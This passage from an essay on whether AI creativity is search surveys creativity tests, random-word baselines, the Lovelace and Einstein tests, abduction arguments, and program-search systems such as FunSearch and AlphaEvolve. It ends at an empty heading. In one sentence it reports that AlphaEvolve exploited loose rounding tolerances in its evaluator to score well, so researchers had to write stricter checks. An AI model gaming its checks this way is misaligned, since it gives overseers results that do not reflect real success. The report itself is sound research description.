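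| A snowflake forms with a unique shape | Yes, if beauty is enough | Hardly | No |
| A program finds a new proof | Yes | Often | Disputed |

The spill is a real case from 1953, when an assistant at the American company 3M spilled some synthetic latex on a canvas shoe. It would not wash off, and that part of the shoe stayed clean while the rest got dirty. The chemists Patsy Sherman and Samuel Smith saw that the substance could protect fabric, and they developed it into Scotchgard. The candidate arose by chance. If the chemists were creative in recognising its value and developing it, which seems fair, then a person can be creative as an evaluator without having generated the first idea.

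Someone who found the monkey's sonnet among its gibberish would also deserve some credit for it, though most of the credit would belong to nobody. Recognising a finished poem takes less work than developing a product.

The agency requirement excludes both the wing and the snowflake because neither was intended, which is odd given how differently they arise. Wings evolved through a process that tries out variations and keeps those that work, whereas water vapour freezes into a snowflake without any such process. Someone who thinks creativity is search therefore has a reason to call evolution creative but not the formation of snow.

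The program that finds a proof is the hardest case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes whether a computer can behave as if it were creative from whether it can really be creative. A computer plainly can behave that way. On the second question, a program that abandons failing approaches and pursues promising ones does something like the choosing and evaluating on Gaut's list. Whether it also understands and judges is in dispute, and the quality of the proof will not settle that.

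### What creativity tests measure

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of creativity, but psychologists measure it by setting short tasks and scoring the answers. In the Alternative Uses Task, people think of unusual uses for an everyday object. *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials* describes a version that gave people six minutes to think of uses for a pen. The researchers counted each person's answers (fluency) and the categories they covered (flexibility), and three raters scored every answer for originality from 1 to 5. Researchers using the task often also score the amount of detail (elaboration).

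The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking apply similar scores to words and drawings. According to *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, scorers judge originality by how far a response differs from the common ones in a reference group. Researchers who followed schoolchildren for 50 years found that the children's scores correlated between 0.20 and 0.29 with later personal achievements. *What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests* adds that the scores did not predict publicly recognised achievements. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is between 4% and 8%. That is respectable for a childhood test after 50 years, and IQ did worse, but it is far too little to identify future inventors.

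If the random program had a dictionary, it could answer "use the pen as a" followed by any noun. It would beat everyone on fluency, because it never runs out of answers, and it would probably do well on flexibility. Its originality score would depend on the scoring method. "Use the pen as a parliament" is certainly rare, so it would earn full marks if only rarity counted, but a sensible rater would reject it. Counting answers doesn't test whether they have value, so raters have to judge that.

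Each item on the Remote Associates Test gives three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and has only one correct answer. The score is the number of items a person solves. A program that guesses one word at random will almost certainly be wrong. But if it could check its guesses and try again, it could get through a vocabulary of 40,000 words well within the 15 seconds per item that *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity* allowed people. *CREATE* (2026) argues that several of these tests are hard for people partly because they strain working memory, which is much less of a problem for a language model.

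Sarnoff Mednick, who devised the test, reported in 1962 that the scores of 20 architecture students correlated at 0.70 with teachers' ratings of their creativity. The sample was too small to prove much, and later studies found weaker and less consistent links between scores and creative work.

### A test that random words pass

The Divergent Association Task is quicker and easier to score, so researchers often give it to language models. People list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A computer represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers worked out from the contexts in which the word appears, so that words with related meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. If θ is the angle between two words' vectors, the score is

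100 × the average of (1 − cos θ) over all pairs of words.

Researchers usually score the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs. "Cat" and "dog" lower the score because their vectors are close together. People who do well also tend to do well on the Alternative Uses Task and some other tests. This is evidence that the tests agree with each other, but it doesn't show that high scorers achieve more creatively outside them.

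In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) tested a program that made 500 lists for this task by drawing nouns at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database. No family of language models they tested scored higher than the program, whatever the setting. In *Probing the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023), a similar program outscored most people and most models.

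The random program has an unfair advantage because it draws on WordNet, which is full of the specialised vocabulary that the usual instructions forbid. The older scoring method also tends to exaggerate the distance between rare words. But random nouns still scored highest when Nakajima and colleagues used a method less sensitive to rarity.

The test can still be useful for people. A person cannot draw words evenly from the whole dictionary, because each word that comes to mind tends to bring related words with it, as the experiments on naming animals showed. Someone who gets a high score has escaped those associations, which may take some skill. The random program has no associations to escape, so a score that can be evidence of ability in a person is not evidence of ability in a machine.

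To fix this, Nakajima and colleagues added a cue word. Every noun on the list must be related to the cue but still differ from the other nouns. Given "unity", for example, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash offered "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition", among others. A model qualifies only if its words are significantly closer to the cues than random words are, and its score is the average distance between its words. All the models qualified, and the smaller ones generally scored higher than the larger ones, whose words were closer to the cues.

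The random enumerator narrowly fails this version. With 539 cues, even a slight average advantage over random words is statistically significant. A program that put one obvious associate of the cue on each list and filled the rest with random nouns would probably qualify and then score very well.

### People against language models

The largest comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), compared the scores of 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task with the scores of 500 lists from each of many models. Several models beat the average person, but none beat the average for the top half of people. The second result is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers chose the top half by their scores on the same test, while each model's average included its worst lists.

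Other studies differ on whether people or models are more creative. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) found that three models did better than 80% of people on average, while a version of DeepSeek R1 did better than only 23%. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 9,198 people with 215,542 model responses in which people were slightly more creative on average.

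Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the human samples. The average human score was 76.95 in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* and 80.86 among the 26,585 people in Zhuo, Tong and colleagues' *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (2026). That gap is more than half the standard deviation among people, so a model that easily beats one group's average might fall below the other's.

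Zhuo and colleagues collected 700 lists from each of 35 models, the largest of which was about 170,000 times the size of the smallest. Scores rose with model size at first, then levelled off, and the fitted curve declined for the largest models. The researchers had to estimate the sizes of the commercial models, and the models also differed in many ways besides size. Still, there is little reason to expect scores to keep rising on a test that a list of random nouns can easily pass.

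A smaller study used tasks closer to what people usually call creative. In *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025) asked 24 students and 24 models to invent words and metaphors, such as "fur missiles" for angry small dogs. The models averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the students 0.48. But English was not the students' first language, and the scoring program relied on a language model, which might favour the way such models write.

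Researchers can also make a model more random by raising its temperature, a setting that gives unlikely words a better chance of being chosen. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's average on the Divergent Association Task to 85.6 this way, higher than 72% of people. *Recipes for Creativity* (Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested temperature on recipes for a baking competition, using criteria adapted from the Torrance tests. The lowest temperature made the recipes less original, but raising it above the middle setting did not significantly improve any of the scores. The judges were language models, which cannot taste food, so this is weak evidence about cooking. It fits the general pattern that extra randomness helps most when nobody checks whether the result makes sense.

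### When every model has the same idea

The Divergent Association Task scores each list separately, so a model can earn a high average while repeating the same words across lists. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" on more than 90% of its lists. People's most common word, "car", appeared on 1.4% of theirs. Two independent lists from the model would therefore both contain "ocean" more than 81% of the time, whereas two people's lists would both contain "car" about 0.02% of the time.

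Models from different companies also give similar answers. Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, gave three standard creativity tasks to people and to models from several companies. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* reports that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. An earlier version of the study, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), describes 22 models and an initial sample of 114 people. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that careful prompting could make individual ideas more novel, but the models still tended to propose digital and technological solutions.

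Patel and colleagues tested whether models' answers are becoming more alike. They gave the Alternative Uses Task to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and measured the distance between the answers of different companies' models, again as 1 − cos θ. The average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 everyday open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

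The comparison used whole answers, so some of the change may come from models adopting the same style rather than the same ideas. But if ideas are converging too, it matters which kind of novelty we care about. A use for a brick may be new to the person who asked for it even if every other model would have suggested it, but it would not be original by the Torrance standard if the reference group consisted of language models.

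The random enumerator would never have this problem, since its answers would be as varied as the dictionary, but they would lack sense. Variety and sense are equally easy to produce separately, so a useful test has to reward answers that combine them.

### The Lovelace tests

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to instruct it to do. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. But a simple mistake in the code can surprise a programmer, so surprise alone is a poor answer to Lovelace.

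Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her objection into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A program passes if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output is not a hardware fluke, but comes from a process that the program can repeat.
3. The program's designers, or others with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output from its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions.

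Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a program called BRUTUS that wrote stories about betrayal. It fails the test because they could explain exactly how it constructed its stories. The random enumerator fails too, even if it prints a sonnet. Nobody could have predicted the poem, but its designer can explain it completely, since the program drew letters at random and they formed a sonnet by chance.

The problem with the third condition is that it depends on who does the explaining. If two teams build identical programs that write identical stories, but only one team can work out how its program does it, that team's program fails and the other passes. A program could also pass today and fail next year because researchers had learned more about neural networks. If we applied the same standard to people, a full explanation of how a poet's brain works would make the poet uncreative.

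Bringsjord and colleagues could answer that the designers must have every chance to investigate, so only a deep failure of explanation counts. But in principle the designers can record every step of an ordinary program's calculation. If that record is enough of an explanation, no ordinary program can pass. If it is not, because nobody can follow billions of steps, a program can pass merely by being too complicated to understand. The test does not show whether the program is creative in either case.

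*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014), by the computer scientist Mark Riedl, drops the condition about explanation. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story, and a set of requirements. In Riedl's example, a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee confirms that an average person could manage the task. The program passes the round if the evaluator accepts that the result is the chosen type of work and meets the requirements. The evaluator then makes the task harder, and the program's score is the average number of rounds it passes across evaluators.

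This test is much more practical because nobody has to understand the program, and unusual combinations of requirements make it difficult to pass by copying an existing story. The random enumerator would fail because it would take far too long. But the story only has to be acceptable, not good, and current language models can meet many such requests. The enumerator would also pass if it had unlimited time and could discard its failures in private, since the evaluator sees only the finished story.

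### What the product can tell us

If a poet wrote a new sonnet and the random program printed an identical one, any definition that concerns only the product would have to treat them alike. Both poems are therefore creative by the standard definition, at least when "new" means new in history, and this remains true if we add that the poem must surprise its readers. To apply these definitions, we need to know about earlier poems and about readers, but not about how either copy was produced. Riedl's test and the psychological tests also assess products. We can learn something about people from them only because we already know a good deal about how people come up with answers.

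The other definitions concern the process, so to apply them we have to know what the maker had already thought of, or what they copied, foresaw or intended. The two sheets of paper contain none of this. The original Lovelace test also concerns the process, but it measures how well someone understands it.

Whether creativity is search is also a question about the process. The standard definition is not enough to answer it, because a poem found by trying a thousand lines could be as new and as good as one that came to the poet whole. The agency requirement is not enough either, since a person can search intentionally or carry out an intention without searching.

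## Whether search can produce a new kind of idea

Every search described so far explored a space that someone had already defined. The anagram solver tried arrangements of six letters, and AlphaGo considered only legal moves. Critics object that search can find members of such a space but cannot define a new one, which is what the greatest creative acts do. For centuries, algebraists looked for a formula that would solve equations of the fifth degree, as the quadratic formula solves those of the second. Niels Abel proved in 1824 that no formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve them all, but his proof did not explain why some of them can be solved that way. Évariste Galois explained it by studying ways of swapping an equation's solutions around, which form what mathematicians now call a group. A search among formulas could not have found groups, because a group is not a formula.

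### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden divides creativity into three kinds, based on the three sources of surprise in her definition. The first is combination. When Macbeth speaks of sleep that "knits up the ravell'd sleave of care", he joins rest with the mending of tangled thread. The second is exploration, as when a chemist works out which molecules one can build from chains of carbon atoms. The third is transformation, which changes the rules. In 1865 August Kekulé proposed that the six carbon atoms of benzene form a ring. Chemists had thought of such molecules as open chains, and the ring gave them a new range of molecules to explore.

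On this division, the objection is that search can combine and explore but cannot transform. But Kekulé's idea makes the boundary between exploring and transforming look less sharp. He kept most of the old rules, including the one that carbon forms four bonds, and gave up the assumption that a chain has two ends. If someone had written all the rules down, a program that dropped them one at a time would eventually have dropped that assumption.

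### Searching among the rules

The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins built a formal framework around this thought in *A Preliminary Framework for Description, Analysis and Comparison of Creative Systems* (2006). It starts with a universe of all possible ideas and adds three sets of rules:

- R fixes which ideas belong to the space.
- T determines how to get from the ideas found so far to the next ones.
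- E determines how good an idea is.

For the KNIGHT anagram, the universe could be every string of letters. R admits the 720 strings that use the six letters once each, T might be the habit of putting -ght at the end, and E is the dictionary. Separating R from T distinguishes different kinds of failure. With the letters of GATHER, the space contains a word in the dictionary, but a solver who always uses -ght never reaches it and needs a new T. If the letters spelled no word, only a change to R would help.

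People can write R and T down as strings of symbols, so a second search can look for better ones. That search needs its own three sets of rules, which set the versions of R and T it may consider, how it moves between them and how it judges them. In Wiggins's framework, transformational creativity is exploration at this higher level. He says it can be prompted when T leads, as it sometimes does, to an idea that breaks R but scores well under E. For example, a chemist who doodles a closed chain and notices that it would explain the behaviour of benzene has a reason to relax R.

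A critic can reply that this only moves the problem up a level, because someone must now define the space of rules. But the regress stops if the rules are written in a general-purpose programming language. Such a language can express any rule a computer could follow, so a search through all possible programs needs no higher level to supply new ones.

So search can reach new kinds of idea in principle, and it may even reach them quickly. Graham Higman and Bernhard Neumann showed in 1952 that a single equation is enough to define a group:

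x / ((((x / x) / y) / z) / (((x / x) / x) / z)) = y,

where a / b means a combined with whatever undoes b. There are 1,430 ways to bracket nine letters on the left, and 3¹⁰ ways to choose all ten letters from x, y and z, which makes about 84 million equations of this form. A computer that printed a billion equations a second would print this one within a tenth of a second. But to find out that it matters more than the others on the list, someone would have to work out what follows from each of them. I have also helped the computer a good deal with hindsight, by telling it to use one operation and three letters.

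The objection is therefore more convincing as a claim about evaluation. To judge a new set of rules, the higher search has to explore the space those rules create, so each trial at the upper level requires a whole search at the lower one. Giving partial credit for apparent progress may also be misleading. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) discusses the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley's argument that the steps towards an ambitious result often look nothing like it. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site. Stanley recommends searching for novelty instead of pursuing an objective. This could find useful steps that a goal-directed search would discard, but someone still has to recognise which ones are worth building on.

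### Zahavy's argument about Einstein

Whether AI systems can do this in practice is a separate question. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models cannot, using Einstein's discovery of general relativity as a test case. In a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein described science as a cycle. The mind jumps from experience to a set of axioms and then deduces consequences that it can compare with experience. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues as follows:

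1. Einstein did not reach his axioms by induction, or generalising from data, because the data gave him no reason to abandon Newton.
2. He did not reach them by deduction, because axioms are what deductions start from.
3. He must therefore have used what Peirce called abduction, and guessed at an explanation.
4. He did so by imagining a bodily experience.
5. Language models have no bodily experience to draw on, so they cannot make the jump.

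In support of the first premise, Zahavy points out that experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A program trained to reduce its errors would have had hardly any to reduce, and it might also have explained the drift by adding a planet.

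The fourth premise rests on a thought Einstein had in 1907, which he called the happiest of his life. He realised that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Similarly, a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region, which physicists call the equivalence principle.

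Zahavy thinks a language model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. It might even have caught the mistake about weak, static gravity that delayed Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann by two years. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also thinks language models can do ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a known disease. He thinks they need world models to go beyond that. These are simulated environments in which an AI can act and see what happens, for instance by cutting the lift's cable.

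The first premise holds only for a system that judges theories solely by how well they fit the data. Einstein, by Zahavy's own account, was responding to a contradiction between Newton's gravity, which acted directly across a distance, and the new theory of electromagnetism, which described forces carried by fields. Zahavy thinks an AI could notice this contradiction. A searcher can learn from a contradiction, as from a bad prediction, that something is wrong, but not what to put in its place.

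The argument also generalises from how Einstein made his discovery to how anyone would have to make one. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer the physicist Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 he proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. No bodily experience suggests this, so Planck's case seems enough to show that a jump does not always depend on bodily experience. Balani and Panda also report two earlier replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin pointed out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, from special relativity and quantum field theory. Feynman already knew the result, however, so his route is weak evidence that anyone would have discovered the theory that way. Farmer argued that some abduction consists of recognising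 that two structures are the same, which may require only a good diagram.

Balani and Panda's explanation is less convincing. They think Planck had to abandon a classical rule because it predicted that a hot body would radiate infinite energy, an error too serious to accept. They say a language model cannot make such a jump because being wrong has no physical consequences for it. But Planck didn't lose any energy by being wrong about radiation either. Historians also describe his motive differently. Planck was trying to account for new measurements at long wavelengths, and he found a formula that fitted them before he could justify it. He then looked for a derivation, and when the methods he trusted failed, he tried a way of counting arrangements that he had long distrusted. He later called this "an act of desperation". His process sounds very much like a search that led to a new kind of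 idea.

### Gangloff's several mechanisms

Zahavy limited his proposal to the physical sciences and said little about mathematics. Gangloff (2026) addresses mathematics in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, and denies that there is a single jump. He describes four ways mathematicians have arrived at new concepts, and thinks current models can do part of the work in most of them.

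| Origin of the concept | Example | What Gangloff thinks models can do | What he thinks they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians' own practice | Turing based his abstract machine on a clerk following rules | Judge a proposed formalisation by what follows from it | Pick out a practice as worth formalising |
| An analogy with science | Kolmogorov and Sinai used entropy, from physics, to tell abstract dynamical systems apart | Possibly all of it, if they acquire good world models | Most of it without them |
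| A stubborn problem | Galois explained which equations have solutions by formula | Find an example or a counterexample | Invent a theory that reorganises the subject |
| A link between distant fields | In 2021 a trained model found a correlation between two kinds of measurement on knots, and mathematicians proved a theorem explaining it | Spot a link between quantities people can already compute | Build a link where none exists |

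He also distinguishes between conjectures that come from noticing a pattern and those that people adopt because they would be useful if true. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey imagined a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and built a curve from it. He proposed that this curve would lack a property called modularity, which other mathematicians expected all curves of its kind to have. Andrew Wiles later proved the theorem by showing that enough of these curves do have it. Gangloff argues that Frey had no list of candidates to search, because nobody had thought of building such a curve.

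According to Gangloff, existing systems look for candidates of a type the problem has already fixed, such as a set or a sequence with certain properties. With more computing power, they would search that type more thoroughly but would not add a new one. He therefore claims that some mathematics is out of reach for these systems, however long they run.

This conclusion depends on the premise that language models work by recombining moves they have learned, which Gangloff says he has not proved. He infers it from the headline results of self-directed AI discovery, which he says nearly all consist of finding an example or a counterexample, like the one that refuted the Jacobian conjecture. He also cites a study in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules of thumb. He says he would lose his bet if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved valuable.

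Gangloff was writing in August, and the pattern has since weakened. The November proofs that VP differs from VNP rule out every short way of computing certain expressions, which no single example could establish. They make it harder to treat AI mathematics as a search for examples, but they don't refute Gangloff, because a proof can settle a general question without introducing a new kind of object.

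It is also hard to maintain that some ideas are completely out of reach, because a standard language model gives every possible next word some probability, however small. It could therefore print any definition that people can write down, including Higman and Neumann's equation. The important questions are how likely it is to do so and whether anyone would then recognise the definition's value. Both concern the efficiency of the search, which Gangloff wanted to set aside. He suggests that a genuinely new concept is short and makes new results provable, but admits that people can apply this standard only in hindsight. Human judges also have trouble recognising the value of a new idea when it first appears. In 1831 the referees of the French Academy of Sciences rejected Galois's paper because they could not follow it.

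### Deutsch on explanations

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks AI lacks the ability to create explanations. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. So he doesn't object to trial and error, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to program the kind of guessing that produces explanations. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". In science this means seeing a problem, which comes before guessing at explanations and testing them.

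Deutsch has also said what would change his mind. He met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity (a theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity) and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing.

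The second half of this test is weaker than the first, because a language model can write a plausible history of any result. People's accounts can be wrong too, as when solvers of Maier's two-string puzzle failed to mention his hint. A log of the problems the model had considered and dropped would be better evidence than its own account.

It is also unclear how much the choice of problem should count. According to Zahavy, Einstein first turned to gravity while writing a review of relativity that an editor had commissioned. He went well beyond the commission, which is perhaps what Deutsch has in mind. But a system that went as far beyond a physicist's request would still have created the explanation.

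### The Einstein Test

Quantum gravity may take a long time, but researchers can learn something sooner by testing AI on discoveries that people have already made. The computer scientist David Harel and colleagues have proposed the Einstein Test. A committee chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it, and the AI system may learn only from this material. The examiners then describe the problem that scientists faced at the time, without emphasising the facts that turned out to matter. If the system requests an experiment that was possible then, they supply the result. The test ends when the system answers or gives up, and the system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better.

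The system must not know the discovery already, and this rules out ordinary language models, which have read countless accounts of relativity. Several groups have trained models only on old texts, for various purposes:

| Model | Size in parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Hla's GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | Before 1900 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | Before 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Several versions, ending between 1913 and 1946 |
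| talkie | 13 billion | Before 1931 |

Hla's project comes closest to running the Einstein Test. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that he trained his model on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to see whether it could work out quantum mechanics. The project also shows how easily later knowledge gets into the training data. According to the model's description, Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version was trained on some text from after 1900, so the project includes another version trained without it.

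Modern knowledge can also leak in after this first stage, when developers train a model to answer questions. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to prevent this in TypewriterLM by restricting its training answers to words found in historical documents. They also compiled 2,344 events to test the model's knowledge and check for any it shouldn't have.

The right cutoff for the training text depends on which step one wants to test. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but he had the idea behind the equivalence principle in 1907 and had used it in a theory of gravity by 1912. A model trained on everything up to 1913 could test whether AI can find the final equations, which Zahavy already thinks plausible. To test the jump itself, the training text would have to stop before 1907. The earliest version of Ranke-4B, which *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes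 in a survey of such models, also has a cutoff too late for that test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model whose cutoff is too late for relativity but early enough for Turing's machine of 1936, Gangloff's clearest example of a new kind of object.

These models are all small because the surviving text from before 1913 is limited. By comparison, AI Productivity notes that estimates of GPT-4's size exceed a trillion parameters. If one of the small models fails, it may be because it reasons badly about everything. A success would be much more informative, unless the examiners did the selecting, for example by drawing 10,000 answers from a model and picking the one that resembled Einstein's. The model would then have generated the idea without evaluating it. Harel and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring the system to indicate when it has an answer.

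### Experiments on abduction

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) looked for the jump in puzzles small enough to mark automatically. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, they define the jump as giving up the natural way to complete some data when the rules exclude it. In their simplest puzzle, two known sets contain one item each, and the model has to fill in a hidden set that connects them. The natural completion is a single connecting item. However, the rules also require an operation on the hidden set that moves something, undoes itself when repeated, and leaves the connecting item in place. Because the hidden set may contain at most three items, the only solution is to invent two more items that the operation swaps.

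Without these constraints, three commercial models (GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave the natural completion in 106 of 108 trials. With the constraints, they found the correct completion in 159 of 162. Two older models that answered without writing out any reasoning broke a rule in nearly all their answers. When Shi and colleagues let four other models write up to 18,000 tokens instead of 12,000, the number of correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432.

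So some language models can reliably abandon a default answer and construct something that was absent from the data. But the researchers acknowledge that they supplied both the constraints and the form of the answer, which fixed R and E in Wiggins's framework in advance. Einstein, by contrast, had to work out for himself which constraints a theory of gravity should satisfy. A program could also pass the simplest puzzle by checking all 25 completions with up to four items in the hidden set.

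A harder task is to work out the rules from their effects. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, gave models a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for describing functions), and a second version whose rules might have been altered. The models often detected a change but had trouble identifying the rule responsible. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them, and more time to reason seemed to help only a little. Balani and Panda describe a similar result from 2025, in which models proposed good hypotheses about simple artificial worlds but much worse ones as the worlds became more complex.

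These results fit Zahavy's remark that finding a fault in a theory is different from finding the repair. They don't support his explanation, because working out which rule of the lambda calculus has changed doesn't require a body. The difficulty could instead be that the number of possible combinations of changes grows quickly, and a guess that gets one change right may still predict the wrong behaviour and so earn no partial credit.

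## How AI systems have found new mathematics

The puzzles in those experiments were small enough for a program to mark, but nobody had been waiting for the answers. In mathematics, AI systems have found results that people had wanted for decades. Because a computer or a referee can confirm that these results are correct, we can ask how much of each discovery came from chance, from search and from what the system had already learned.

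### Searching for programs

*Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (2023), by Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system called FunSearch. One problem in the paper is to collect as many lists of eight digits as possible, each digit being 0, 1 or 2, without including a "line". A line is three lists that have, in every position, either the same digit or three different ones. Mathematicians call a collection with no line a cap set. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 lists, so the number of possible collections, 2⁶⁵⁶¹, has 1,976 digits.

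FunSearch doesn't search those collections directly. A person writes a short program that takes the lists in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The system then looks for a better priority rule by repeating four steps:

1. It picks earlier rules from a database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model writes a new rule.
3. An evaluator runs the program with the new rule and counts the lists it collects.
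4. If the program worked, the system stores the rule and its score, and the rule can seed later rounds.

One rule produced a collection of 512 lists, beating the previous record of 496. Only four of 140 runs produced a collection that large. A run typically involved about a million proposals, so there was about one success for every 35 million proposals.

The loop resembles Dawkins's program for breeding a line of *Hamlet*, and its evaluator also gives partial credit, since a set of 480 lists scores higher than one of 460. But its generator is much better, because a language model has learned what working code looks like, while random changes to the letters of a program nearly always produce something that won't run. Chance still mattered, as the 136 unsuccessful runs show, but the model's proposals were fairly sensible to begin with.

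AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses the same kind of loop with stronger language models and can rewrite whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20%.

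This kind of search finds whatever scores well, which may not be what its users wanted. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Adam Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). The system sometimes exploited flaws in the evaluator, such as a loose tolerance for rounding errors, so they had to write stricter evaluators. People therefore supplied much of the judgement in these discoveries, by choosing the problem, the form of the answer and the way to score it.

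### Plain repeated sampling

When Novikov and colleagues removed the selection between rounds on two problems, giving the language model the same starting program every time, the results were worse. But Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal reported in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) that simple methods, including drawing many independent proposals and keeping the best, matched or beat more elaborate evolutionary systems. On mathematical problems, the results depended mainly on how people had set up the search space and what knowledge they had put in the prompt. Xu and colleagues also found that changing only the problem description changed the ideas that models generated. If this holds generally, the evolutionary process matters less than the knowledge that the model and its users start with.

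Sampling a model repeatedly can work surprisingly well when there is a reliable way to check its answers. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model try to fix bugs in real software and used tests to check each fix. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts.

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 250 attempts, that chance is 92% if p = 1%, but only 2.5% if p = 0.01%. If every software problem had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved in one attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. But 44% remained unsolved, so the model's chances on those problems were very low. More attempts are an inefficient way to make up for a model that hardly ever generates a correct solution.

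### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers can improve the generator with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than the originals with one attempt per problem, but that the originals caught up and often solved more problems when both had hundreds of attempts. They concluded that the training had mainly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, with somewhat less variety.

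One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can get the right answer by luck. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found valid reasoning for most of them. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, the trained models kept their advantage even with many attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model failed however many attempts it was given.

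The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model could in principle print almost any text, so in one sense training can't add a solution. But suppose training raises a proof's probability from one in 10⁴⁰ to one in ten. The proof would then turn up in about ten samples on average, when before no feasible amount of sampling would have found it. It seems unreasonable to deny that the model has gained an ability, even if only a probability changed.

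### The Jacobian counterexample

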